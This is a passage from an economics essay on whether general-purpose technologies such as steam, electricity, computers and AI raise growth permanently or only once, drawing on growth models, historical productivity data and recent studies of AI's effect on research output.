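Research productivity fell in nearly every case, and it was close to constant in fewer than 5% of the listed firms. In cancer research, however, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Ideas in a new field may get easier to find before they get harder, in which case β would start negative. A young GPT could then produce accelerating growth for some years and still have only a level effect.

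Computer chips are the most relevant case for GPTs. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Yet β for chips is the lowest positive value in the table, because density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by only 7%. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research effort rose so fast because chips are useful everywhere, and that this increase drove research productivity down. With β at 0.2, doubling the productivity of chip research would eventually make chips 32 times as dense, which is still a level effect, like the 26% gain in the economy-wide example.

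### The case for fully endogenous growth

The opposing evidence comes mainly from long series of national data. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, point out that the growth of American research input fell to a third of its earlier rate after the early 1950s, with no matching fall in productivity growth. This is a serious problem for a semi-endogenous model with a high β. If β is 3 and the growth of research effort drops from 6% a year to 2%, the growth of A should fall from 2% to 1.33% in about 14 years and to 0.9% in 50. In a fully endogenous model, by contrast, steady growth requires only a steady share of resources in research.

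Other studies of this kind agree. *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* finds that a century of data from rich countries supports the fully endogenous models, which economists often call Schumpeterian. *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory* lists seven macroeconomic studies that reached the same conclusion. Ziesemer (2024), in *Evidence on an endogenous growth model with public R&D*, confirms important assumptions of a recent model by Huang, Lai and Peretto.

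A defender of semi-endogenous growth can answer that other temporary forces, such as rising education and a better allocation of workers, kept productivity growing while research slowed. Jones's rough breakdown of American growth since 1950 supports this. The national studies also have to use proxies for the number of products, and the result depends on those proxies. The studies of individual technologies avoid that problem but cover only part of the economy. They are the better evidence on the narrower question of whether β is zero within a product line, and they clearly indicate that it is above zero.

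### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies of US Census data challenge the idea that research has become less productive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms from 1977 to 2021. They object that Bloom and colleagues use productivity growth to measure the number of new ideas, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like a shortage of ideas.

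Patents per dollar of research rose, however, and so did breakthrough patents. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. The link between patents and growth didn't weaken. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker at the start of the period and 3.7 points more at the end. The growth that firms' own patents don't explain declined after the 1990s. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less easily from one firm to another.

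Their results make it harder to argue that researchers are running out of things to invent. But a steady flow of patents per researcher isn't enough for a permanent rise in the growth rate. If a firm with 100 patents adds ten a year, its stock grows by 10% in the first year, but by only 5% a year once it has 200. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research predicts more patents, but not necessarily a faster growth rate of patents.

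Their findings are even compatible with an economy-wide β of 3. Suppose β is 0.5 when A counts ideas, so that each researcher produces more new ideas as knowledge accumulates, as the patent data suggest. If research effort grows by 4% a year, the number of ideas grows by 8% a year. If 6% more ideas raise productivity by only 1%, productivity grows by 1.33% a year, and β in terms of productivity is 0.5 × 6, or 3. Doubling research productivity would quadruple the number of ideas and raise total factor productivity by 26%, as before.

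*The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and also found that research had become much more effective at raising a firm's output. But rivals' research had improved too, so each innovation became obsolete sooner. For example, if a firm adds 100 units of useful knowledge a year and loses 15% of its stock to obsolescence each year, the stock levels off at about 667 units. If it loses 30%, the stock levels off at about 333. Individual firms can therefore earn high returns on research while overall growth is slow, because part of what one firm gains is a loss to its competitors.

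Luintel and Pourpourides (2026), in *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, tested directly for scale effects and found them in 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016 but not in 19 rich ones. They explain the difference with a semi-endogenous model in which more research raises growth while a country has little accumulated knowledge, and the effect shrinks as the country approaches its long-run path. Excluding China and India makes the estimated effect of research labour on income growth about two-thirds smaller. The results for rich countries are also more relevant to new GPTs, since much of the growth in emerging economies comes from adopting existing technology.

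### If both mechanisms operate

Growth could come partly from research that gets harder (the semi-endogenous part) and partly from research that doesn't. *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?* (Cozzi, 2021) combines the two and finds that the long-run outcome depends on whether growth is possible without the semi-endogenous part. If it isn't, long-run growth follows the semi-endogenous formula, whatever the other part contributes. In that case, a GPT would have to change β or the growth of research effort to raise the growth rate permanently.

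If growth can continue without the semi-endogenous part, the two parts may simply add up. Suppose the semi-endogenous part has a β of 3 and research effort grows by 4% a year, so that it would give 1.33% growth on its own. If the fully endogenous part contributes 0.5 percentage points, total growth is still 1.33% in the long run, because the extra 0.5 points make ideas in the semi-endogenous part harder to find until that part contributes only 0.83. A GPT that doubled the fully endogenous part to 1 point would leave long-run growth unchanged. The fully endogenous part determines the long-run rate only when it exceeds 1.33 points. A GPT that raised it from 1 point to 2 would therefore raise growth permanently, from 1.33% to 2%, even though ideas in the rest of the economy kept getting harder to find.

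## Checking the models against steam, electricity and computers

Historians have enough data on steam, electricity and computers to look for level effects, permanent rises in the growth rate, and the slump that begins the Helpman–Trajtenberg cycle. They can work out when each technology contributed to growth and roughly how much, but it is much harder to establish what growth would have been without it.

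### Steam

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth into contributions from labour, from each type of capital and from total factor productivity. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied the method to British steam power between 1760 and 1910. Steam raised output per worker because each worker had more steam power to use (capital deepening) and because steam power became cheaper to supply.

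In factories and mines, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910. Income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income, so capital deepening contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or 0.09 percentage points a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was nearly £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year when spread over forty years. Crafts made similar estimates for railways, which ran on steam from the beginning.

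| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways (points a year) | Steam in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's improved engine, as Crafts notes in the published version of 2004. Even then steam accounted for only about a third of the growth in British output per worker. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained cheaper for many purposes. Steam didn't match water power in total horsepower until 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. High-pressure engines became economical in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. By 1870 almost half of all steam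 power was still in mining and cotton, and farming hardly used it.

Over 150 years, these contributions add up to about 21 percentage points, so steam left output per worker roughly 23% higher. Steam's contribution to growth rose, peaked and declined, as one would expect from a level effect with a very long surge in growth.

However, the estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam brought to people who didn't pay for it. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 but possibly important afterwards, when better engines and steamships encouraged industry to concentrate in large towns. Including them would probably make steam's estimated contribution larger and even later. Growth accounting also doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without steam. Investors would presumably have put some of the money spent on steam into waterwheels and canals instead, and some other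 investments would not have been worth making.

### Electricity and computers

In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Jovanovic and Rousseau compare electricity and information technology in the United States. They start each era in the year the technology reached 1% of its potential use in the median industry. For electricity this was 1894, about when the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant opened, and the era ended around 1930, when adoption levelled off. For information technology it was 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor, and adoption was still rising when they wrote.

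Growth in output per hour was rapid around 1870, fell in the 1890s as electrification began, and picked up after 1915. Growth was falling again before 1971 and kept falling for some time afterwards. Computers spread more slowly than electricity had, although their price fell at least a hundred times faster.

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) compared computers with steam and electricity and found that the contribution of computers was already relatively large before 1995. His 2003 paper gives Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's figures for American businesses outside farming. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the two contributions of information and communications technology (ICT).

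| Period | Growth of output per hour | From using more ICT | From better production of ICT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

In this accounting, ICT explains the entire acceleration of the late 1990s. Even in the first period, ICT contributed 0.68 percentage points, more than steam's highest contribution of 0.38. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust generously for improvements in computer quality, but Crafts roughly estimates that this adds only about 0.2 points.

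Computers' contribution to growth depended on businesses installing them ever faster. ICT capital earned 6.3% of income in the last period, so a contribution of 1.02 points means that ICT capital per hour worked was growing by about 16% a year, doubling in little more than four years. If that growth had slowed to 5% with the same income share, the contribution would have fallen to 0.3 points. An economist who extrapolated from 2001 might therefore have mistaken the effect of rapid installation for a permanent rise in the growth rate.

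The boom ended within a few years. Syverson (2026) reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 and by only about 1.5% in the 2010s. An extra 1.5 points a year for nine years leaves output per hour about 14% higher, which again looks like a level effect. According to Syverson, growth was also 1 to 1.5 points a year faster during earlier booms connected with GPTs, which lasted a decade or two.

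### Steady growth since 1870

Income per person in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870, as Jones and others have emphasised. During that time the country adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet, and none of them produced a visible, lasting rise in the growth rate.

Each technology may have had only a level effect, with growth always returning to a rate set by something else, such as the growth of research effort. Or growth from older sources may have been declining, and each new technology kept the total from falling. The following invented figures show that both explanations fit a constant 2%.

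| Period | Reading 1: GPTs | Reading 1: other sources | Reading 2: GPTs | Reading 2: other sources | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 1920–1970 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 1970–2020 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2% |

If no more GPTs arrived and each had only a level effect, growth would eventually fall to 1.5% on the first reading and to 0.5% or less on the second. The second set of figures would also fit if each new GPT had permanently raised the growth rate by half a percentage point while falling research productivity lowered it by the same amount. Steady growth is therefore compatible with permanent rises, provided that a decline elsewhere offset them.

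Growth accounting cannot supply real numbers for the table, because spillovers from a GPT are counted under "other sources". Comparing periods doesn't help much either. Suppose annual growth varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. To be reasonably confident that the average had risen by half a point, one would need almost 300 years of data both before and after the change.

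The first reading is simpler, since the second requires a close offset lasting 150 years. That offset would be less of a coincidence if inventors turn to new technologies because the old ones are no longer profitable, as they do in De Vaal, Yetkiner and van Zon's model. Jones's breakdown of growth since 1950 also contains several temporary forces that happened to add up to a steady rate. On balance, the record is better evidence against a permanent rise with nothing offsetting it than for either reading.

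The earlier shift to modern growth fits neither reading well. In Crafts's figures, British total factor productivity did not grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 0.3% a year until 1831 and by 0.75% a year from then until 1899. If the technologies of the time had only level effects, growth should have returned to nearly zero once they had spread. Nor could they have simply kept growth from falling, because there was no growth between 1760 and 1780 to preserve. Steam alone can't explain the change, because it contributed just 0.02 percentage points a year before 1830.

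A succession of level effects could still explain the lasting rise in the growth rate if major inventions were rare before the Industrial Revolution and became regular afterwards. The cause of the rise would then be whatever made them regular, rather than any single technology.

### The initial slump

Jovanovic and Rousseau find that productivity growth was lower in the electrical and computer eras than in the decades just before each technology arrived, as the Helpman–Trajtenberg model predicts. But the computer era is weak evidence for the model, because the decline began more than ten years before 1971, the date they use for the arrival of computers. Moving that date back to the large machines of the 1950s to fit the slump would mean that the slump no longer tested the model.

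British data also count against some economists' view that growth slowed in the late nineteenth century because steam had nearly exhausted its potential while electricity was still new. Crafts finds that growth in industrial output per worker did fall, from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911. But over roughly the same periods, the contribution of additional steam engines to that growth rose from 0.11 to 0.20 percentage points. Industry was still installing steam power quickly, so an end to its spread can't have caused the slowdown.

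The best-known case for delay concerns the dynamo, or electric generator. Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo* used it to argue that people expected results from computers too soon. Thomas Edison's power station in New York opened in 1882, but electricity's main boost to American growth came about forty years after the first commercial stations. Factory electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate, citing David's work. At first, many textile mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts, so they missed the gains from reorganising the factory.

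Delay and slump are different predictions. If few factories use electricity, it can't add much to growth, but growth need not fall below its previous rate. A slump requires people to give up output now to prepare for the new technology. David's history strongly supports the delay and gives weaker support to the slump.

Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe's *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007) attributes the delay to factories' accumulated knowledge of their existing methods. Suppose experience has made a steam-powered factory 40% more productive than when it opened, and a new electric factory starts only 30% ahead of a new steam one. The owner of the old factory has no reason to switch yet. The gains come late even after adoption, because an electric factory reaches its potential only with experience. In the model, a transition as slow as the one after electrification occurs only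 if people have already built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology. Later technologies might therefore spread faster.

### Investment that nobody measures

Measured productivity can also slump when nothing is wrong with the economy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that businesses have to retrain workers and redesign their operations before they can make good use of a GPT. This work creates a lasting asset. National accounts mostly count the costs of the work but not the asset, so they understate productivity at first. Later the asset helps to produce goods that are counted, and the accounts then overstate productivity because they leave the asset out of the inputs.

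Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and for ten years its firms put 3% of their resources into redesigning how they work. Each year's effort creates an asset worth 3, which never wears out and yields 10% a year. Measured output falls to 97 in the first year, recovers to 99.7 by the tenth, and reaches 103 when the redesign is finished and all resources return to ordinary production. Measured productivity also dips and then rises, which gives the J-curve its name. True total factor productivity, calculated by counting each asset as output when it is created and as capital afterwards, stays constant throughout.

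From then on measured output stays at 103, so the error no longer affects the growth rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that in their full model, too, the mismeasurement of growth disappears in the long run, even if the investment continues. The J-curve can therefore make a surge look later and steeper than it was, but it cannot turn a level effect into a permanent rise in the growth rate.

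"The Productivity J-Curve" uses share prices to estimate the missing investment. If investors value a firm's computers at much more than their replacement cost, the difference may reflect the accompanying training and reorganisation. The paper's abstract reports that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The version published in 2021 attributes the 2017 gap to assets connected with computer hardware and software.

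These numbers imply that official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. Growth slowed by about 1.5 points after the computer boom, so the correction accounts for at most a fifth of the slowdown. It accounts for less if the statistics also understated growth during the boom, as the 11.3% gap suggests they might have. The method also assumes that share prices are right, so during a bubble it would count investors' excessive optimism as useful assets.

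A dip in measured productivity can mean that firms are building something valuable or that they are wasting money on a technology that will achieve little. Syverson warns that slow growth in the statistics doesn't show that a technology is having no effect, and he and his co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade. The warning is correct, but it also means that it may take a long time for the data to show that a believer in the technology is wrong.

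### Is "general-purpose technology" a useful category?

Some economic historians doubt that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to support a theory. Alexander Field, whose 2011 criticisms Bekar and colleagues set out and answer, observed that the cotton gin had one purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. He also argued that theorists had misread the history of electricity, since it was the steam turbine that made commercial power possible, and engineers had been developing the dynamo for decades.

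Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter definition. Besides having the usual properties, a GPT must contribute to wider social and economic change and have no close substitutes. The felt-tipped pen fails because people could write with something else. Electricity passes. They define it as the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing current, so the theory doesn't depend on the dynamo being decisive. They compare the category to economists' habit of grouping very different industries together as monopolies or competitive markets, which is useful for only some questions.

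Other critics have used data to test whether electricity qualifies as a GPT. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that later patents in other fields cited electrical patents less widely than expected for a GPT. Bekar and colleagues object that the inventor of an electrical appliance has no legal reason to cite electricity, although the appliance is useless without it. In Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou's view, GPT theory had to predict at least an eventual surge in productivity. They found only modest productivity gains from electricity and concluded in 2014 that the theory isn't a helpful way to think about long-term growth.

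But a technology can be very important without causing a slump or a visible surge. Suppose growth from existing technologies starts at 2% a year and falls by 0.1 percentage points every year, while a new GPT's contribution rises by the same amount. Total growth stays at 2% for twenty years. By the end all of it comes from the GPT, and output is 49% higher than at the start. Without the GPT, growth would have reached zero and output would be only 22% higher. This is the second reading of the American record on a smaller scale. Bekar and colleagues call this pattern rejuvenating growth, and they argue that only the early models made slumps and surges inevitable. They list technologies that had no clear slump and surge, including railways, the iron steamship and the laser. The laser fitted into existing shops, hospitals and factories without much reorganisation.

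This is a good answer to critics who expect a surge from every GPT, but if growth can fall, rise or stay the same after a GPT arrives, aggregate productivity data can neither confirm nor refute the theory. We then can't infer much about a technology's effect on long-run growth from the fact that it meets the definition of a GPT. Ristuccia and Solomou's result is a more serious problem for models like Petsas's, in which growth should be noticeably higher once every industry has adopted the technology.

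### AI in the productivity figures

AI has so far had only a small effect on measured productivity. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, but Syverson notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also traces it mainly to causes that predate generative AI, and *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of it. In November, Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) called the signs of an AI effect "debatable and not large". It estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom, but those gains come from extra spending, not higher productivity. In July, Furman had told Feng Difan of the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026) that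 AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year.

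## Adding AI as an aid to human researchers

AI has had a small effect on measured productivity so far, but it could still have a larger one through research, because better research takes years to raise output. The smallest change that adds this effect to a growth model is to keep people doing the research and have AI make them more productive. This raises θ in the research equation and leaves everything else the same.

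### From hybrid corn to deep learning

In 1957 Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had to use the method to develop varieties for each area before farmers there could plant hybrid corn, and good hybrids became available in different areas at very different dates. Evenson and Kislev (2005) also distinguish the hybrid method from usable varieties. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite Griliches's phrase in a footnote and say that it corresponds closely to their notion of a GPT, applied to agriculture.

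The two ideas overlap, but a technology can fit one without fitting the other. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, adapt a classification from earlier work:

| | Not a method of invention | Method of invention |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a GPT** | Bessemer converter (for making steel), industrial robots | Hybrid corn |
| **GPT** | Steam power, electricity, autonomous vehicles | Information technology, deep learning |

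Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is in the table because of Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*. One of their examples is Atomwise, a start-up that uses neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. The paper contrasts such uses with robotics, which mainly automates existing work, and reports a strong shift from 2009 towards application-oriented research on learning systems.

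If this classification is right, steam and electricity are poor guides to AI's effect on research. Computers are a better guide, and the growth rate fell back after the computer boom. Earlier methods of invention didn't visibly raise American growth permanently either. Baily and colleagues' list of these methods includes General Electric's corporate laboratory (1900), the IBM mainframe (1964) and the DNA sequencer (1973). Growth stayed near 2% a year throughout, although the rising difficulty of research could have hidden their effect.

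### One gain or a continuing one

When β is above zero, a single rise in θ has only a level effect, even if θ doubles. Suppose instead that θ grows for ever at the rate h. Growth of A can be constant only if the increases in θ and S together offset the drag from A^(−β), so

growth rate of A = (n + h) / β

growth of output per person = (n + h) / (β × (1 − α))

With n at 4%, β at 3 and α at one third, an h of 2% raises the growth of A from 1.33% to 2% and the growth of output per person from 2% to 3%. This rise is permanent and doesn't depend on a knife-edge value of β. If β is 3.1, the growth of output per person still rises from 1.9% to 2.9%.

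The assumption that θ never stops growing is demanding. At 2% a year, θ doubles every 35 years, so each researcher must be 7.4 times as productive after one century and 55 times as productive after two centuries. The table compares endless improvement with improvement that stops after thirty years.

| Year | Growth of A, endless gains | A relative to old path | Growth of A, gains stop in year 30 | A relative to old path |
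|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57% | +1% | 1.57% | +1% |
| 30 | 1.85% | +10% | 1.85% | +10% |
| 50 | 1.95% | +23% | 1.52% | +17% |
| 100 | 2.00% | +70% | 1.36% | +21% |
| Long run | 2.00% | No limit | 1.33% | +22% |

If θ grows by 2% a year for thirty years and then stops growing, it ends up 82% higher, which produces the same 35% level effect as in the trial case for the four-step test. A model that sets h at 2% indefinitely therefore assumes the permanent rise in the growth rate, and it needs an account of what keeps improving.

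One candidate is the technology itself. Baily and colleagues calculate that the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by 24% a year between 2007 and 2024. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. But these figures describe the researchers' tools, whereas h measures how much more the researchers achieve.

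Another possible source of growth is skill in using AI. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, distinguishes ordinary scientists from AI experts and argues that better AI helps more when a larger share of scientists are experts. If experts are twice as productive as other scientists, raising their share from 10% to 100% increases average productivity by 82%. Growth from this source then ends because the share can't rise any further.

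Older research tools complicate the calculation because their improvement may already be part of the 2% trend. If they raised θ by 1% a year, β must be 3.75 to give the same growth. If AI only replaced this 1% as the older tools stopped improving, growth would stay at 2%, and reaching 3% would require an h of 3.5%. Baily and colleagues similarly warn that, in the economy as a whole, if the gains from machine learning and earlier computing are fading, generative AI must match them just to maintain growth.

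### When AI helps with only some of the work

Rapid progress in AI can coexist with very slow growth in θ if other research tasks hold up the work. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the semi-endogenous growth model) models this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) with a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many tasks to make progress as fast as possible. No task can fully replace another.

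In one of his main examples, progress depends on the harmonic mean of what the laboratory achieves at each task, an average that gives heavy weight to the slowest ones. AI then multiplies research productivity by

1 / (1 − s × (1 − 1/√κ))²

where s is the share of the budget that initially goes to the tasks AI performs, and κ is how many times better AI becomes at them.

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, and machines, buildings and materials for the rest. If everything in that last third became infinitely productive, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. The tasks it covers would no longer delay anything, which gives a factor of 1.5. Laboratories could also move the money they had spent on those tasks to the remaining ones, which gives another factor of 1.5.

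AI can't do the job of a particle accelerator or a laboratory building, so Jones also considers AI that performs only half of the non-labour tasks. The limit is then 1.44. The next table applies his formula to this case, assuming AI becomes ten times as productive every decade.

| Decades | AI's productivity | Research productivity (θ) | Average growth of θ in that decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
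| 1 | 10 | 1.27 | 2.4% a year |
| 2 | 100 | 1.38 | 0.8% a year |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.42 | 0.3% a year |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.43 | 0.1% a year |
| No limit | No limit | 1.44 | 0% |

AI improves at the same rate throughout, but h falls almost to zero within forty years. With β at 3, the result is a level effect that raises output per person by 20%. The gains shrink because a small improvement in AI raises research productivity only in proportion to AI's share of the budget. As AI gets cheaper relative to what it does, that share falls from 17% to 6% after one decade and 2% after two.

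If AI's share of research spending stayed constant however cheap AI became, the same progress in AI would instead raise θ by 3.8% a year for ever, and output per person would grow by 3.9% a year. But this requires research tasks to substitute for one another to exactly the right degree, which makes it another knife-edge case. If tasks are even slightly harder to substitute, AI's share shrinks and the extra growth eventually disappears.

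AI could also keep raising θ by taking on more tasks. Jones calculates that if AI took over a quarter of researchers' current tasks and became infinitely productive at everything it did, progress would be four times as fast. Even with infinitely productive AI, an h of 2% requires people's share of tasks to shrink by about 1% a year. People would do 37% of their present tasks after a century and 14% after two, so the model would gradually become one in which AI replaces researchers.

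These limits differ between fields. Jones expects far larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, than in drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments. He also notes that the long-run effect on growth is probably smaller than the initial one, because the evidence suggests that β is above zero.

### What Baily and colleagues mean by "sustained"

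Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the features of both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. It can fill gaps in imperfect data, such as blurred telescope images, and help social scientists analyse large bodies of text. Simulated copies of physical systems can replace some experiments. AI can also draft literature reviews and grant applications, but Baily and colleagues leave open whether this saves time once people have checked the drafts.

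Their evidence for its use in research comes from three sources:

- **Patents:** An index of American AI patents began climbing in 2018, soon reached a level 50% higher, and has stayed there since 2019.
- **Prompts:** Scientists make up 0.9% of American workers but account for 6.4% of the requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The 2025 version by Baily and colleagues adds that tasks directly related to scientific discovery account for only 0.9% of all requests.
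- **Earnings calls:** Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research.

None of this measures research productivity. The patents are for AI inventions, which people may have made without AI's help, and the increase came before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The other two sources show that researchers use AI, or that companies talk about it. The evidence seems better described as "suggestive", as in the abstract of the 2026 article, than as "strong", as in its conclusion, although "strong" there refers only to evidence of potential.

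Baily and colleagues say that methods of invention "yield a sustained increase in productivity growth" by making research cheaper. Cheaper research means a higher θ, so whether the increase is permanent depends on β and on whether costs keep falling. They don't present a growth model that would settle this. In their 2025 version, they call generative AI's features an encouraging sign that it "will raise the level of productivity", and say that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that level. "Sustained" is therefore best read as long-lasting, which is compatible with a level effect.

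### A permanent lead for the knowledge-producing sector

Bontadini and colleagues calculate a long-run growth rate. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces knowledge such as software, research results, designs and marketing, and a downstream sector, which uses that knowledge to make everything else. Much of the upstream sector consists of departments inside ordinary firms. AI makes upstream work more productive, partly because software developers and researchers use AI-based software. This makes knowledge cheaper, so downstream firms use more of it.

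The extra growth in output per hour is

a × (p + k / w)

where a is the upstream sector's advantage in annual productivity growth, p is its share of output, k is the share of income that goes to the knowledge it has produced, and w is labour's share. The first term is the gain from producing knowledge more efficiently, and the second is the gain from using more of it.

For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues set a at 2.5 percentage points, p and k at 0.15, and w at 0.6. This gives 2.5 × (0.15 + 0.15/0.6), or one extra percentage point of growth a year. For Europe, they assume an advantage of 1 point and shares of 0.10, which gives about 0.3 points. Their other combinations give between 0.07 and 2 points.

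The figure of 2.5 points comes from recent American data. Productivity in software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in the business sector as a whole between 2012 and 2017, and 4.7 points faster between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the increase of 2.6 points to generative AI, which is generous because most of the second period came before ChatGPT. They also treat all software's contribution to growth in that period, about 1 point a year, as a sign of AI's effect, though they acknowledge that firm conclusions would need further research. Furman's estimate for AI alone is far smaller.

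The model permits a permanent rise in the growth rate by the four-step test, but only because the upstream advantage never ends. If the advantage lasted thirty years, the same numbers would give a level effect of roughly 35%. The model has no equation that makes ideas harder to find. Upstream productivity grows partly through free knowledge from universities, government laboratories and open-source software, and the model doesn't explain how that knowledge grows.

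Under the research equation, the assumed extra 2.5 points of upstream productivity growth require an h of β × 2.5%. If β for software were 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for computer chips, research productivity would have to rise by only 0.5% a year. If β were 3, it would have to rise by 7.5% a year indefinitely, doubling about every nine years.

The shares could change too. American firms already invest about 18% of output in such knowledge, but Bontadini and colleagues chose 0.15 because AI might reduce costs without an equal increase in demand. If the shares eventually fell to 0.05, the extra growth would drop from 1 percentage point to 0.33, even with the same upstream advantage. The model also does not estimate how long the economy would take to reach the higher growth rate.

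### Measured effects on researchers

Direct evidence of AI's effect on θ is scarce. In early drafts, Baily and colleagues cited a 2024 paper by Toner-Rodgers that purported to show that AI greatly accelerated materials discovery. His institution and prominent researchers later questioned the paper's veracity. In their 2025 version, Baily and colleagues write that credible evidence on scientific research would still be a timely contribution.

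Most newer studies count papers. Kusumegi and colleagues used 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and inferred from the abstracts' wording which authors had begun to use AI. As *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports, AI use was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science).

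Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the method would produce such a result even if AI had no effect. The method dates adoption from the first month in which software flags one of an author's abstracts as AI-assisted. The month before can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be a month when the author posted little. In their simplest case, if the software flagged 30% of papers at random, output in the month before the first flag would be 30% below normal on average, and a return to normal would look like a rise of 43%.

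They then tested this on real arXiv data. Replicating the original method gave an average increase of about 43%. Flagging abstracts that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find" instead gave 45%. Random flags gave 35%, and applying the AI detector to a period before ChatGPT existed gave 12%.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies that these comparisons are biased towards reproducing the real effect. After adjusting the random flags to match how often the detector flags a paper, it still finds a substantially larger increase among AI users. It also notes that the original study warned against a causal reading. Renault and colleagues don't claim that AI has no effect. A positive effect therefore remains plausible, but its size is unknown.

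A randomised experiment avoids the problem of deciding who adopted AI and when. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, studied 31,020 arXiv preprints from early 2024. For about half of the preprints, chosen at random, they emailed AI-generated comments to the authors. They sent the other authors nothing. Over the next month, the authors who were sent comments posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others. Revisions were rare, so this amounts to only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments is larger.

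The experiment shows that AI feedback leads some researchers to revise their work, but more revisions don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and the AI systems of 2024 were much weaker than today's. The effect was clear among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, and close to zero among authors with an affiliation in an English-speaking country. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the social and behavioural sciences. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from removing a language barrier, which can happen only once.

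Growth in the number of papers may also overstate growth in knowledge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. But AI use is also associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics across science and 22% less engagement between scientists. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the extra output, since productive scientists may be more likely to use it.

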